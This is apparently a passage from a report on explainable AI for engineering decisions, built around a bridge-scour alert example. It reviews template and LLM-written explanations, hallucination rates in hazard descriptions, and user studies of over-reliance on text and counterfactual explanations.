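The simplest method is a template. A developer writes the sentences once, leaving gaps, and a program fills the gaps with feature attributions. For the bridge, with the Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.20, the result could be:

> The foundation has a 60% risk of failing in the next flood. A sound pier with no scour would have a 10% risk. Scour of 2 metres adds 30 percentage points, and a wide crack in the pier adds 20.

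Template-generated text contains only claims that the developer wrote, so it is as faithful as the attributions behind it. But templates are rigid. Inputs that lower the risk need different wording from those that raise it, a model with dozens of inputs needs a rule for choosing among them, and an engineer who repeatedly sees the same three sentences may stop reading them.

A large language model can vary the wording. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, gave a list of attributions to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, and asked it to write a narrative. For the bridge, their request would contain:

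1. an instruction to turn the explanation into readable text
2. the attributions, in the form (scour depth, 2 metres, +0.30) and (wide crack, yes, +0.20)
3. a note that each entry gives an input's name, value and contribution
4. a sentence on what the model predicts, which tells GPT-4o what the contributions measure
5. if the developer wants a particular style, a few narratives written by hand as examples.

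Lay readers seem to like such narratives. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Martens and colleagues in which general users found the narratives more convincing than the original SHAP output in 93% of cases. This result shows only that the narratives are plausible, so a developer still has to check whether they are accurate.

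Zytek and colleagues check each narrative automatically with a second GPT-4o prompt, which compares it with the attributions and scores it for accuracy, completeness and how closely its style matches the hand-written examples. A word count determines its score for conciseness. If a narrative scores badly, the system can show the user a chart instead.

The grader's accuracy marks matched human marks on 48 of 50 test narratives. It passed one of the 16 inaccurate narratives and failed one of the 34 accurate ones. An early version of the prompt often missed errors in narratives that gave the right number but the wrong direction. In the bridge example, such an error would have been a claim that scour had lowered the risk by 30 points when it had raised it.

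Adding five hand-written examples raised the average style mark from 2.5 to 3.6 out of 4 but lowered the share of narratives that passed for accuracy from 100% to 78%. Some of the failures were probably the grader's mistakes. For instance, it rejected a correct sentence about a mushroom, and it seems to have marked down phrases such as "larger file size" because it had no typical size to compare them with. Zytek and colleagues conclude that high-risk uses may need a better grader. Even a perfect grader would compare the text only with the attributions, so it would pass an accurate account of a faulty sonar reading.

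A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can describe a picture directly, without using attributions. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, built one for chest X-rays. A convolutional network turns the X-ray into feature maps, which go both to a classifier that predicts a finding, such as pneumonia, and to a text generator that explains it. The generator, trained on sentences from radiologists' reports, also receives the classifier's answer, so if the classifier wrongly predicts pneumonia, the generator will tend to write the kind of sentence a radiologist would write about pneumonia. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-4V can write the prediction and its explanation together, which leaves no separate list of attributions to check the text against.

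### A fluent summary with one false claim

A language model might describe the bridge alert like this:

> This bridge has a 60% risk of foundation failure in the next flood, six times the risk for a sound pier with no scour. The main reason is that the current has scoured away 2 metres of soil from around the foundation, which adds 30 percentage points. A wide crack in the pier, which has grown since the last inspection, adds another 20.

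Suppose the crack has been the same width for ten years. The bridge model had no information about growth, because its crack input is only a yes or a no from the latest photograph. The language model added the claim that the crack had grown because growth often comes up in sentences about cracks in piers.

The engineer couldn't detect the error from the paragraph alone, because the numbers are right and add up, and cracks do grow. Yet the false claim could change the engineer's decision. A growing crack suggests that the pier is moving, which is a reason to close the bridge at once instead of waiting for divers, who might have found that the sonar was wrong. To catch the error, the engineer would need the old inspection photographs or a list of the model's inputs. A grader like the one in Explingo has that list and might detect that crack growth isn't on it.

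### How often hazard descriptions are wrong

Researchers call such unsupported claims hallucinations, and in 2026 two groups measured similar errors in descriptions of building sites. In *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models*, Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4V 260 photographs in which annotators had marked 421 hazards, and asked it what hazards were present. They counted a reported hazard as a hallucination if the photograph contained none of the visible signs that its category requires. By that definition, 55.0% of the hazards GPT-4V reported were hallucinations, and it missed about a third of the real ones.

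Four other models had similar rates, from 44.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62.3% for the openly available LLaVA-1.6. All five are more than a year old, so current models may make fewer such errors.

Orooje and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by retrieving similar cases. Their system converted each new photograph into a list of 512 numbers, with similar scenes getting similar lists. It then found the five closest matches among 1,040 annotated photographs of other scenes and gave their annotations to GPT-4V as precedents. In some versions, GPT-4V also had to follow a checklist, which allowed it to report a hazard only if it identified all three of an unsafe behaviour, an unsafe physical condition and an organisational failure, such as a missing barrier.

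| What GPT-4V received with the photograph | Real hazards reported | Reported hazards that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| A general question | 65.8% | 55.0% |
| Step-by-step instructions | 70.3% | 34.2% |
| The checklist | 86.1% | 8.1% |
| Similar cases | 89.8% | 4.3% |
| Similar cases and the checklist | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| The same, followed by a written report citing regulations | 89.6% | 6.1% |

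Retrieval greatly reduced hallucinations, but the checklist alone achieved most of the same reduction. The last row is the most relevant to written explanations. The system had already settled which hazards were present, but writing the final report raised the hallucination rate from 1.0% to 6.1% because the report sometimes mentioned hazards that the earlier steps had not confirmed.

Retrieval also works only when the database contains a relevant case. For about 10% of the real hazards, none of the five retrieved photographs showed the same type of hazard. The hallucination rate was 26.3% in those cases and 3.8% in the rest. Electrocution hazards were a particular problem, with only 13 examples among the 1,674 hazards in the database. A bridge owner would face the same difficulty, since few photographs exist of foundations about to fail. Orooje and colleagues also traced a third of the remaining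 false reports to details from the retrieved cases that had influenced the description of the new case. The system might do worse on an unfamiliar site, because the test photographs came from the same three public collections as the database.

Smaller models, which can run on a computer at the site, perform worse. *Integration of Object Detection and Small VLMs for Construction Safety Hazard Identification* (Adil, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 1,833 photographs. The best performer overall, Gemma-3 4B, was right about only 24.5% of the hazards it reported when it worked from the photograph alone. When a separate program supplied the locations of workers and machines, that figure rose to 60.1%, but the share of real hazards the model found fell from 57.0% to 43.7%.

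With the same change, its explanations improved from 0.63 to 0.82 on a measure of how closely their meaning matches that of reference texts, which GPT-4o drafted and a trained annotator corrected. The model therefore wrote much more like a competent inspector but missed more than half of the hazards, so a safety manager who judged it by its prose would overestimate its ability to detect them.

Neither group tested whether people accept false descriptions. Orooje and colleagues asked two safety professionals to look at sample reports. The professionals found the structured reports easier to check than GPT-4V's unaided answers, but they made no decisions with the reports. The experiments that measured decisions come from other fields.

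### Text, speech and charts from an AI that was always right

*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) is an early comparison of formats in which 375 people judged the credibility of online claims. Each participant rated four claims from 1 to 100, and a rating counted as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale. A control group worked without AI, while five other groups received an AI assessment as text, speech, charts, charts with text, or charts with speech.

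The text came from a template. It gave the system's verdict, the probability that the claim was true, and the number and credibility of the web sources for and against it. The speech was the same text read aloud by software.

| Format | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| No AI | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and speech | 55.3% |
| Speech | 55.6% |

Every format except charts alone did clearly better than no AI. Scores on the Trust in Automation questionnaire did not differ measurably between the groups, so people did not report more trust in the formats they followed most.

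The AI in this experiment was always right, so the results measure how strongly each format persuaded people and cannot show whether text would have helped anyone catch a mistake. The formats also differed slightly in content, because the text stated the verdict in words while the charts, as Robbemond and colleagues describe them, showed only the numbers. Some people may have done better with text because it told them the answer.

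### Doctors and an AI that was wrong 30% of the time

Kayser and colleagues tested a fallible AI with trained users, which Robbemond and colleagues had not done. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's finding alone, the finding with a Grad-CAM heatmap, the finding with a written explanation, and the finding with both. The written explanations typically gave the sign's location in the lung and how severe or certain it was.

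For each X-ray, participants read the AI's suggested finding, such as "pneumonia", and some details about the patient. They rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. Kayser and colleagues chose the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time in every condition. They told participants that each condition used a different AI, although the same classifier made all the predictions. They also varied the order of the conditions so that practice and tiredness would not favour any one condition. The most accurate fifth of participants earned double pay.

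At the end, participants ranked the four supposed AIs:

| Condition | Mean rank (1 is best) | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 40.0% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7% |

Participants liked text so much more than heatmaps that they misjudged the AI's accuracy. On average, they thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text.

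Despite this preference, accuracy across all cases did not differ measurably between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, participants who had only text accepted more of its suggestions. They were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who had text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who had only a heatmap. Text also raised overall agreement with the AI to 67.3%, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanation types.

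### Good and bad explanations of right and wrong advice

An explanation can be wrong when the prediction is right, and the reverse. Three radiologists rated every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. This rating measures whether the explanation is true of the patient, not whether it is faithful to the classifier. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating, which gave four combinations:

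| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | Convincing | Misleading |
| Poor explanation | Confusing | Revealing |

A convincing explanation gives sound reasons for accepting a right answer, and a revealing one is so poor that it helps people notice that an answer is wrong. In one case of the second kind, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanations helped participants see the mistake. Both kinds help the user because the quality of the explanation matches the quality of the advice.

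The other two cases do harm. In a confusing case, the AI is right but its explanation is poor, so the user may reject good advice. In a misleading case, the explanation is largely true but the conclusion is wrong. In the bridge example, the AI might correctly report a long dark line near the waterline but call it a crack when it is a stain. The engineer sees the line in the photograph, exactly where it was described, and accepts the alert.

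Text did the most harm in misleading cases, where a good explanation accompanied wrong advice. Participants who read such an explanation were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation. In confusing cases, where a poor explanation accompanied correct advice, participants with text were 6.6 percentage points more accurate than those with heatmaps, because a poor written explanation put them off less than a poor heatmap did. Both results fit a tendency to go along with text regardless of its quality. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the text's assertive tone and human style may be responsible.

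Participants judged heatmaps more critically than text. When explanation and advice matched in quality, adding a heatmap to the text made participants 7.1 points more accurate than text alone. A reader can compare the two and notice, for example, that the text describes the left lung while the heatmap highlights the right. But engineers can't limit a system to matching cases, and over the full set of X-rays the combination had no measurable advantage. Showing both is a reasonable precaution against over-reliance on text, though it takes about seven seconds longer per X-ray than showing no explanation.

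Text explanations did not clearly make participants surer of their decisions. When participants accepted a finding, they were about as likely to choose "definitely" over "maybe" in every condition. This measure is rough because it has only two levels and doesn't cover participants who rejected the finding. The results still suggest that text led people to accept more predictions without feeling more certain about them, so a developer who monitored only user confidence would have missed the over-reliance.

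### Written explanations against a bare prediction

Kayser and colleagues found their clearest differences between text and the conditions with heatmaps. Marusich and colleagues compared text explanations with no explanation. Their 320 participants, recruited online, predicted either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. One group saw only GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. The other groups also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

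The explanations did not significantly change the accuracy of people's decisions (F = 0.91, p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and a later, exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. Kayser and colleagues found the same pattern in different tasks with lay users. Following more wrong predictions would explain why relying more on an AI that was usually right did not improve accuracy.

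Marusich and colleagues found that more persuasive wording did not increase reliance, contrary to their expectation. Reliance seemed to fall with the extremely persuasive explanations, and people took longer to decide. Those explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have made readers suspicious. Calmly worded explanations may therefore be riskier than pushy ones, because they give readers no reason to be on guard.

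After each decision, participants rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. They were somewhat more confident when they were right, and the explanations did not change the strength of that link. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, which may have kept their confidence realistic, but the engineer with the bridge alert would not get this feedback.

### Longer answers and higher confidence

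The length of a written answer can affect confidence on its own. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with language models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most of the questions were too hard for participants to answer unaided or came from a trivia quiz, and the models answered between 50% and 63% of them correctly.

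People who saw the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. In a second experiment, with 179 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. More certain wording also raised confidence. Developers can correct the problem by matching the wording to the model's own confidence, which made people in the experiment better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

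These participants rated their confidence in the AI's answer, while those in the other two experiments reported their confidence in their own decisions. The results are compatible because a long explanation can make an AI seem more reliable without making users more confident in what they decide.

The fluent summary of the bridge alert is 50% longer than the template version, and the extra text includes the false claim that the crack is growing. If engineers respond as these participants did, they will have more confidence in the summary that contains the error. Engineers know far more about bridges than the participants knew about their questions, which may protect them, but general knowledge of bridges would not tell them whether this crack had grown.

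## What-if scenarios and counterfactuals

An accurate summary of the bridge alert may still leave out what would have to change for the alert to stop. Several kinds of software answer such "what if" questions, but their answers can look alike and mean different things.

A counterfactual starts from the prediction the user wants and finds an input that would produce it. The engineer asks what would stop the alert, and the program shows that a scour depth of less than 0.25 metres would. A what-if control starts from an input and calculates the prediction. The engineer moves a slider to a scour depth of 1 metre, and the model recalculates the risk as 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.40. Both tools use only the model that issued the alert, so they repeat any mistake in it.

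A forward simulation calculates how the structure itself may behave. For the bridge, engineers would enter the shape of the riverbed, the type of soil and the expected flow, then use physical equations to estimate how deeply the flood will erode the riverbed and whether the foundation will hold. The simulation can also be wrong, for instance if the soil is softer than the engineers assumed. But it doesn't depend on the alert model, so it could show the foundation failing in a scenario that the alert model rates as low-risk. If a screen labels all of these outputs "scenarios", an engineer could easily mistake a counterfactual for a simulation.

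### Searching for the smallest change

Many inputs would stop the alert, including a sound pier with no scour at all, but a completely different bridge tells the engineer little about this one. Counterfactual programs therefore look for the smallest change that gives the desired answer. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, state this search as an optimisation problem. For the bridge, it would be:

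minimise d(x̂, x)

subject to f(x) < 0.25

Here x̂ is the real input (2 metres of scour and a wide crack), x is a changed input, f(x) is the risk the model calculates for x, and d is the distance between the two inputs.

The developer has to define that distance, and the definition can change the answer. With the crack still there, the risk is 0.2 × (1 + s), which falls below 0.25 once the scour is less than 0.25 metres deep, a change of 1.75 metres. With the crack repaired, the risk is 0.1 × (1 + s), so the scour must be less than 1.5 metres deep, a change of 0.5 metres plus one repair. The program will suggest both changes if the developer counts a crack repair as equivalent to 1 metre of scour, but only the scour change if the repair counts for more than 1.25 metres. The distance leaves out the cost of the work unless the developer includes it.

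Developers can also forbid some changes. Maragno and colleagues keep categorical inputs, such as "crack" or "no crack", fixed and change only the numerical ones. That suits the bridge, because nobody can repair a pier in the days before a flood. The counterfactual is then "If the scour were just under 0.25 metres deep instead of 2 metres, the system would not have issued an alert." Repairing the crack alone would not have prevented the alert, because the risk would still be 0.1 × 3 × 1 = 0.30.

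### From a point to an interval

A point counterfactual gives a single value for each input. Because the search minimises the change, the point usually lies very close to the threshold, so a small error in carrying out the change can leave the prediction as it was. If a crew filled the hole to 0.26 metres, the risk would be 0.252 and the alert would continue.

An interval counterfactual gives a range instead. With the crack present, the alert stops at any depth from 0 up to, but not including, 0.25 metres. To find such ranges, Maragno and colleagues require the whole neighbourhood of x to give the desired answer:

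minimise d(x̂, x)

subject to f(x + e) < 0.25 for every e between −ρ and ρ

The developer chooses ρ, which is half the width of the range. The program cannot check every value of e, because there are infinitely many, so it looks for the worst one and corrects for it. For the bridge, with ρ set to 0.125 metres, the search would go like this:

1. Find the nearest depth that stops the alert, which is just under 0.25 metres.
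2. Look for the most dangerous depth within 0.125 metres of it. That is about 0.375 metres, where the risk is 0.275 and the alert returns.
3. Require x to stop the alert even with this error added, and search again. The new answer is just under 0.125 metres.
4. Check the neighbourhood again. It now runs from 0 to just under 0.25 metres and contains no depth that triggers the alert, so the search ends.

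With ρ set to 0.05 metres, the same search would return a range from 0.15 to 0.25 metres. A depth of 0.1 metres would also stop the alert, but it lies outside the range. Such a range guarantees the outcome for values inside it but gives no information about values outside it. Similarly, in Maragno and colleagues' example, a loan applicant learns that any salary between $50,000 and $54,200 would bring approval, and might wrongly conclude that a higher salary would not.

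The guarantee also holds only while the model stays the same. If developers retrained the bridge model and its multiplier rose from 0.10 to 0.11, the limit would drop from 0.25 metres to about 0.14. Maragno and colleagues prove that, however wide the interval and however slight the change to the model, there is a case in which the counterfactual stops working.

### Why stopping the alert does not make the bridge safe

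The bridge counterfactual is faithful because it correctly describes when the model would issue no alert. But just below the threshold, the model's predicted chance that the foundation will fail in the next flood is still almost one in four. Falling below the threshold stops the alert but doesn't make the foundation any stronger.

A repair can also change the model's input without reducing the danger. Suppose a crew fills the hole with loose gravel. The sonar now shows a level riverbed and the predicted risk falls to 0.20, but the flood washes the gravel away in its first hour. The model was trained on past bridges, and if most of those with shallow scour had never lost their soil, it has no basis for predicting how a refilled hole will behave. Similarly, if the crew painted over the crack, the camera would no longer detect it and the predicted risk would halve, but the pier would be just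 as weak.

A model can make good predictions from inputs that occur alongside failures without causing them, so changing such an input in the real world may not prevent a failure. Love and colleagues therefore warn against inferring causes from statistical associations, and want explanations in construction to draw also on studies of the mechanisms involved. For the bridge, that could mean a forward simulation of the flood or records of how refilled foundations have held up.

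People easily miss this distinction. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) showed this in two experiments with a total of 364 participants, who had to advise a friend, Tom, on how to increase his salary. Some learned that an AI had predicted a salary below £30,000. Others also read counterfactuals, such as that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse. The nine factors included a postgraduate degree, which plausibly raises pay, and an office plant, which does not.

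Participants who read the counterfactuals recommended these steps more strongly than those who saw only the prediction, but the two groups gave similar ratings of how well the factors predicted salary. The counterfactuals seem to have changed people's beliefs about what would work without changing their beliefs about what predicts salary. The effect was fairly small, and it did not clearly appear for the degree or for the choice between the public and private sectors, perhaps because participants already believed these affect pay.

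Tešić and Hahn also asked participants how confident they were in their ratings of the factors as predictors. In the first experiment, counterfactuals made no clear difference compared with the prediction alone. In the second, people who read them were more confident, but this doesn't show that their judgements were better.

In the second experiment, some participants read a warning that AI systems learn correlations and that these factors may not cause higher salaries. Among those participants, counterfactuals no longer led to stronger recommendations of the steps than the prediction alone did. Engineers know more about the causes of bridge failure than most people know about the causes of high pay, and few would paint over a crack to make a pier safer. They are more likely to be misled about the gravel repair, because filling a scour hole sounds like sensible engineering.

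### Ground settlement above a tunnel

Tunnelling can make the ground above sink, which may damage buildings and pipes. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used counterfactuals to explain predictions of this settlement for the San-yang Road tunnel in Wuhan, China. Their model condenses many measurements into a smaller set and passes these to a neural network. It predicted settlement better than two standard methods, AdaBoost and random forests.

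They then used the counterfactuals to assess how important, necessary and sufficient each factor was. In the bridge example, reducing the scour is necessary to stop the alert, because repairing the crack alone leaves the risk at 0.30. It is also sufficient, because the alert stops once the scour is shallow enough, even if the crack remains.

For the tunnel, Zhan and colleagues identified a main path of risk from the pressure in the bubble chamber to cutter-head speed and then to the equipment's inclination. The bubble chamber holds compressed air that helps support the ground in front of the boring machine, and the cutter-head is the rotating face that digs. Operators can adjust the pressure and speed during the work, so they could act at once on a counterfactual about either.

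That makes a causal mistake more dangerous. Suppose operators raise the pressure whenever they reach soft ground, which sinks more than firm ground. High pressure would then coincide with more settlement in the records, even if it prevented worse settlement. A model trained on those records could produce the counterfactual "With lower pressure, the predicted settlement would have been acceptable." An operator who lowered the pressure in response could make the ground sink further.

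Choosing the model's inputs more carefully can reduce this danger. *Causality-Guided Explainable Deep-Learning Model for Managing Tunnel-Induced Ground Settlement Risks* describes a model that uses only inputs with a strong estimated causal effect on settlement. This should exclude some factors that accompany settlement without causing it. It might not prevent the mistake about pressure, because pressure does affect settlement and the model could still learn the wrong direction for that effect from records that don't describe the soil well enough.

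Zhan and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals can make risk models more transparent and help people trust them. A case study of one tunnel can show what such explanations look like and which factors they identify, but testing whether they lead engineers to trust the right predictions would require comparing engineers' decisions with and without them. Researchers have also built counterfactual displays for pulp-mill operators, but the larger experiments on how people respond to counterfactuals used salaries, loans and house prices.

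### Intervals, understanding and confidence

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared point counterfactuals with ranges, which it calls region-based counterfactuals. The 252 participants, recruited online, played loan applicants whom a model had rejected. Each participant saw one type of counterfactual in one format: a table, a sentence or a set of number lines. The content was the same in all three formats.

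Participants then answered 12 questions about the model. For four of these, they predicted its decision on a new application, with answers ranging from "very likely to be rejected" to "very likely to be accepted". VanNostrand and colleagues measured confidence by how often a participant chose "very likely" over "somewhat likely".

| Measure | Point | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
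| "Very likely" answers (of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |
| Self-rated understanding (of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |

Ranges did better on all three measures, and participants' comments suggest why. Many of those shown ranges checked whether each value fell inside the range, while many of those shown points guessed from how close the new application was to the suggested one. Closeness can be misleading, as in the bridge example, where a depth of 0.26 metres triggers the alert and a depth of 0 does not, even though 0.26 is much closer to the point counterfactual.

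The format of the explanations mattered less than their content. Using a table, a sentence or number lines had no clear overall effect on people's understanding, confidence or reported trust. Ranges raised people's confidence when shown in tables or sentences, but did not measurably raise it when shown on number lines. People who read sentences took about eight minutes to answer the questions, compared with six for those who saw number lines.

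The extra confidence seems at least partly warranted, because more confident participants also tended to answer more questions correctly. That link is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysis pooled both types of counterfactual. Ranges raised both confidence and scores, which would produce a link even if confidence were unrelated to accuracy among people who saw the same type. In addition, the questions tested whether participants could predict the model's decisions. An engineer could be rightly sure that the alert will stop at 0.2 metres without knowing whether the alert was correct.

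Of the 252 participants, 69 were confused about why the model had selected particular values, and some objected to suggestions that seemed illogical, such as borrowing more to get a loan approved. Such doubts can be useful. If a faithful counterfactual showed that deeper scour would stop a bridge alert, the engineer would have a good reason to distrust the model.

### Handing decisions to the AI

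In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested whether intervals also change how much people rely on an AI. They randomly assigned 236 people recruited online to one of four groups. Each group saw a model's house price predictions with either no explanation, SHAP scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described changes to the house that would lower the predicted price by €50,000.

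The experiment had three parts. For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and any explanation, estimated the price themselves and then learned the true price. For the next 20, they estimated the price and guessed what the AI would predict before seeing its prediction. For the last 30, they chose whether to estimate each price themselves or leave it to the AI. Each error lowered their score, and a higher score gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

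In the first part, people shown intervals estimated prices more accurately than people shown no explanation. SHAP scores and point counterfactuals did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount, though the result for point counterfactuals was close to significance (p = 0.079). The differences between the explanation types were not significant either, so the experiment does not establish that intervals are better than point counterfactuals. In the second part, no group was clearly better than another at guessing the AI's predictions.

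In the last part, only the interval group handed significantly more decisions to the AI than the group without explanations (p < 0.01). This held whether the explanation was a sentence, a table or a picture. But for half of these houses, Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten features, such as the size of the garden. All the groups then chose the AI most of the time, and the advantage of intervals disappeared. People who know that they lack information may rely on the AI whether or not they have seen an explanation. The bridge engineer, who has no recent report from divers, is in much the same position.

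Relying more on the AI probably helped these participants on average, because they tended to make larger errors when they made their own estimates. But this is the same kind of gain as interface B's over interface A, where people did better simply by accepting more from an AI that was usually right. With better-calibrated reliance, participants would let the AI estimate the houses on which it was more accurate and estimate the others themselves. Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, and they say an experiment would need to do so to show whether the extra trust was warranted.

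Participants also made a different kind of choice from the engineer, who needs to judge one particular alert. They decided whether to use the AI for a given house before seeing its prediction, so they had no prediction or counterfactual to check. Their choices reflect an opinion of the AI formed over the first 40 houses.

What-if controls, which let users choose the scenario, may increase trust too, but the evidence is very limited. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, Sunny (2025) divided 15 people among four versions of a loan-approval game. Average reported trust was 4.22 out of 5 with interactive explanations and 2.98 without explanations. With about four people in each group, one or two enthusiastic participants could have produced much of that difference.

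Each participant used both an AI that was about 90% accurate and one that was about 65% accurate. Sunny reports that people were more accepting of the less accurate AI when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. Because the study measured trust with a questionnaire, the results do not show whether participants used the controls to find the AI's mistakes or forgave them.

### Accepting right and wrong loan predictions

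In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) recorded which predictions people accepted from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Their 288 participants approved or rejected loan applications. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its model confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: similar cases, a SHAP chart, a rule or three point counterfactuals. After eight practice loans with feedback, each participant decided on eight more without feedback, five of which the AI predicted correctly.

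The task was hard. Averaged over the conditions, participants accepted 69.5% of the right predictions and 76.8% of the wrong ones, which gives a D of about −0.07, slightly worse than accepting predictions at random. Only three predictions were wrong, so this result depends heavily on which loans were chosen. In one of the three, the AI recommended a loan that should have been rejected, with high model confidence, and 85.4% of participants accepted the recommendation.

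Counterfactuals came closer than any other explanation to improving accuracy, but the result (p = 0.0149) missed the 0.01 threshold that Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They found no differences when they compared the groups directly. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP chart.

A later, exploratory analysis tested an interaction, comparing the effect of counterfactuals on reliance when the AI was right with their effect when it was wrong. Cau and Spano describe the result as an increase in reliance when the AI was right, but it could equally mean that people accepted right predictions as often as before and wrong ones less often.

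Their analysis of accuracy points to this second reading. If wrong predictions were the reference case, as the labels suggest, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and left them almost unchanged when it was right. A correct decision about a wrong prediction means rejecting it, so counterfactuals may have reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance. That would help an engineer, but the baseline was the group that worked without AI, and the direct comparisons found no clear advantage over showing the prediction alone.

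## Experiments on structural damage assessment

Researchers have run few experiments on how people respond to AI explanations when assessing structural damage. Such experiments would be more useful to bridge engineers than studies of loan approvals or house price estimates, because those tasks are very different from judging whether a bridge is safe. Papers on structural health monitoring, which uses sensors and cameras to detect damage in bridges and buildings, often claim that explanations will build engineers' trust without testing whether they do.

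### Promises of trust

Shamszadeh, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Structural Health Assessment*, argue that opaque models undermine trust in safety-critical assessments. They propose an explainable boosting machine, which engineers can read directly. It learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the values, so the curves are both the model and its explanation. The model estimates how close a reinforced concrete beam is to failing along a diagonal crack, from inputs that include the width of the crack, the depth of the beam and the amount of steel in it. If two beams have equally wide cracks, it predicts that the deeper one is further from failure.

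An engineer can compare that pattern with structural theory, and because the model consists of these curves, they cannot misrepresent it. But Shamszadeh and colleagues present results about the model, not about engineers' use of it. The model estimated the load on beams not used in its training, as a percentage of the load that would break them, with a typical error of 10.40%. A study would need to give engineers some incorrect estimates to find out whether the curves help them catch errors.

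*Explainable AI-Based Surface Damage Recognition for Automated Structural Health Monitoring* (Bergantin, Falcone and Forestiero, 2026) uses Grad-CAM heatmaps and describes its system as enabling "trustworthy deployment". The evidence is a benchmark test in which the system detected damage more accurately when it outlined the damage before classifying it. This supports the outlining step but doesn't show how people respond to the heatmaps.

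In *Explainable Deep Learning for Structural Health Monitoring in Smart City Infrastructure*, Yusuf (2026) checked when the explanations could be believed. The thesis uses recordings from the Z24 bridge in Switzerland, where researchers had lowered a pier in steps to imitate settlement. A neural network learned the vibrations of the healthy bridge and gave a high score to anything unusual. Yusuf argues that a maintenance engineer can't act on a score alone. Yusuf therefore trained a second, simpler model to reproduce the scores from 92 named features of the vibrations, and used SHAP to explain the simpler model.

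When the pier had settled 80 mm, the network separated damaged from healthy vibrations almost perfectly. The tests began at 20 mm of settlement, but the simpler model reproduced the network's scores reliably only from 80 mm onward. SHAP software could draw an equally neat chart at 20 mm, when an early warning would be most valuable, and an engineer could not tell from the chart that it was unreliable. Yusuf tested all this on the recordings and did not involve engineers.

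Samsami and Nassar report that researchers who study inspection heatmaps usually show a few examples and judge them satisfactory themselves. Their own study improved on this by collecting ratings from an engineer, but it used only one engineer and did not record any decisions.

### Human explanations presented as an AI's

Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023) measured decisions in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*. Their participants judged building damage from satellite images taken before and after a disaster, a task that often delays relief work.

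The explanations came from people. Morrison and colleagues first asked 60 people, recruited online, to assess ten pairs of images, mark the evidence and write reasons that would convince others. Four kinds of reasoning were common enough to test:

| Kind of explanation | How it argues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | From what happened to the building | There was a flood here, so the building must be damaged |
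| Before and after | From changes between the two images | The building in the first image has gone |
| Extent | From how much of the building is damaged | About half of it has collapsed |
| Surroundings | From how many buildings or how much of the area is affected | One building has gone but the others are unharmed |

Another 60 people then did the same task with what they believed was an AI, but its verdicts, marks and reasons were answers from the first group. This let Morrison and colleagues test kinds of explanation before anyone had built software to produce them. The explanations were therefore not faithful to any model, and they were probably quite plausible, since their writers had been trying to convince people.

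After some training, each participant worked through four cases, with five stages in each:

1. the two images alone
2. the AI's verdict on the level of damage
3. marks on the images showing where the AI had supposedly looked
4. a short text for each mark
5. an overall written explanation.

At every stage, participants chose one of four levels, from "no damage" to "destroyed", and placed a pin on the damage. They also rated their confidence in that level on a four-point scale.

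In one case, both the AI's verdict and its marked location were right. In two others, the verdict was right but the location was partly or completely wrong, and in the last the verdict was wrong. Morrison and colleagues divided participants into four groups of 15 and paired the explanations with the cases differently in each group, so 15 people saw each combination of explanation and case.

### A wrong verdict and a wrong location

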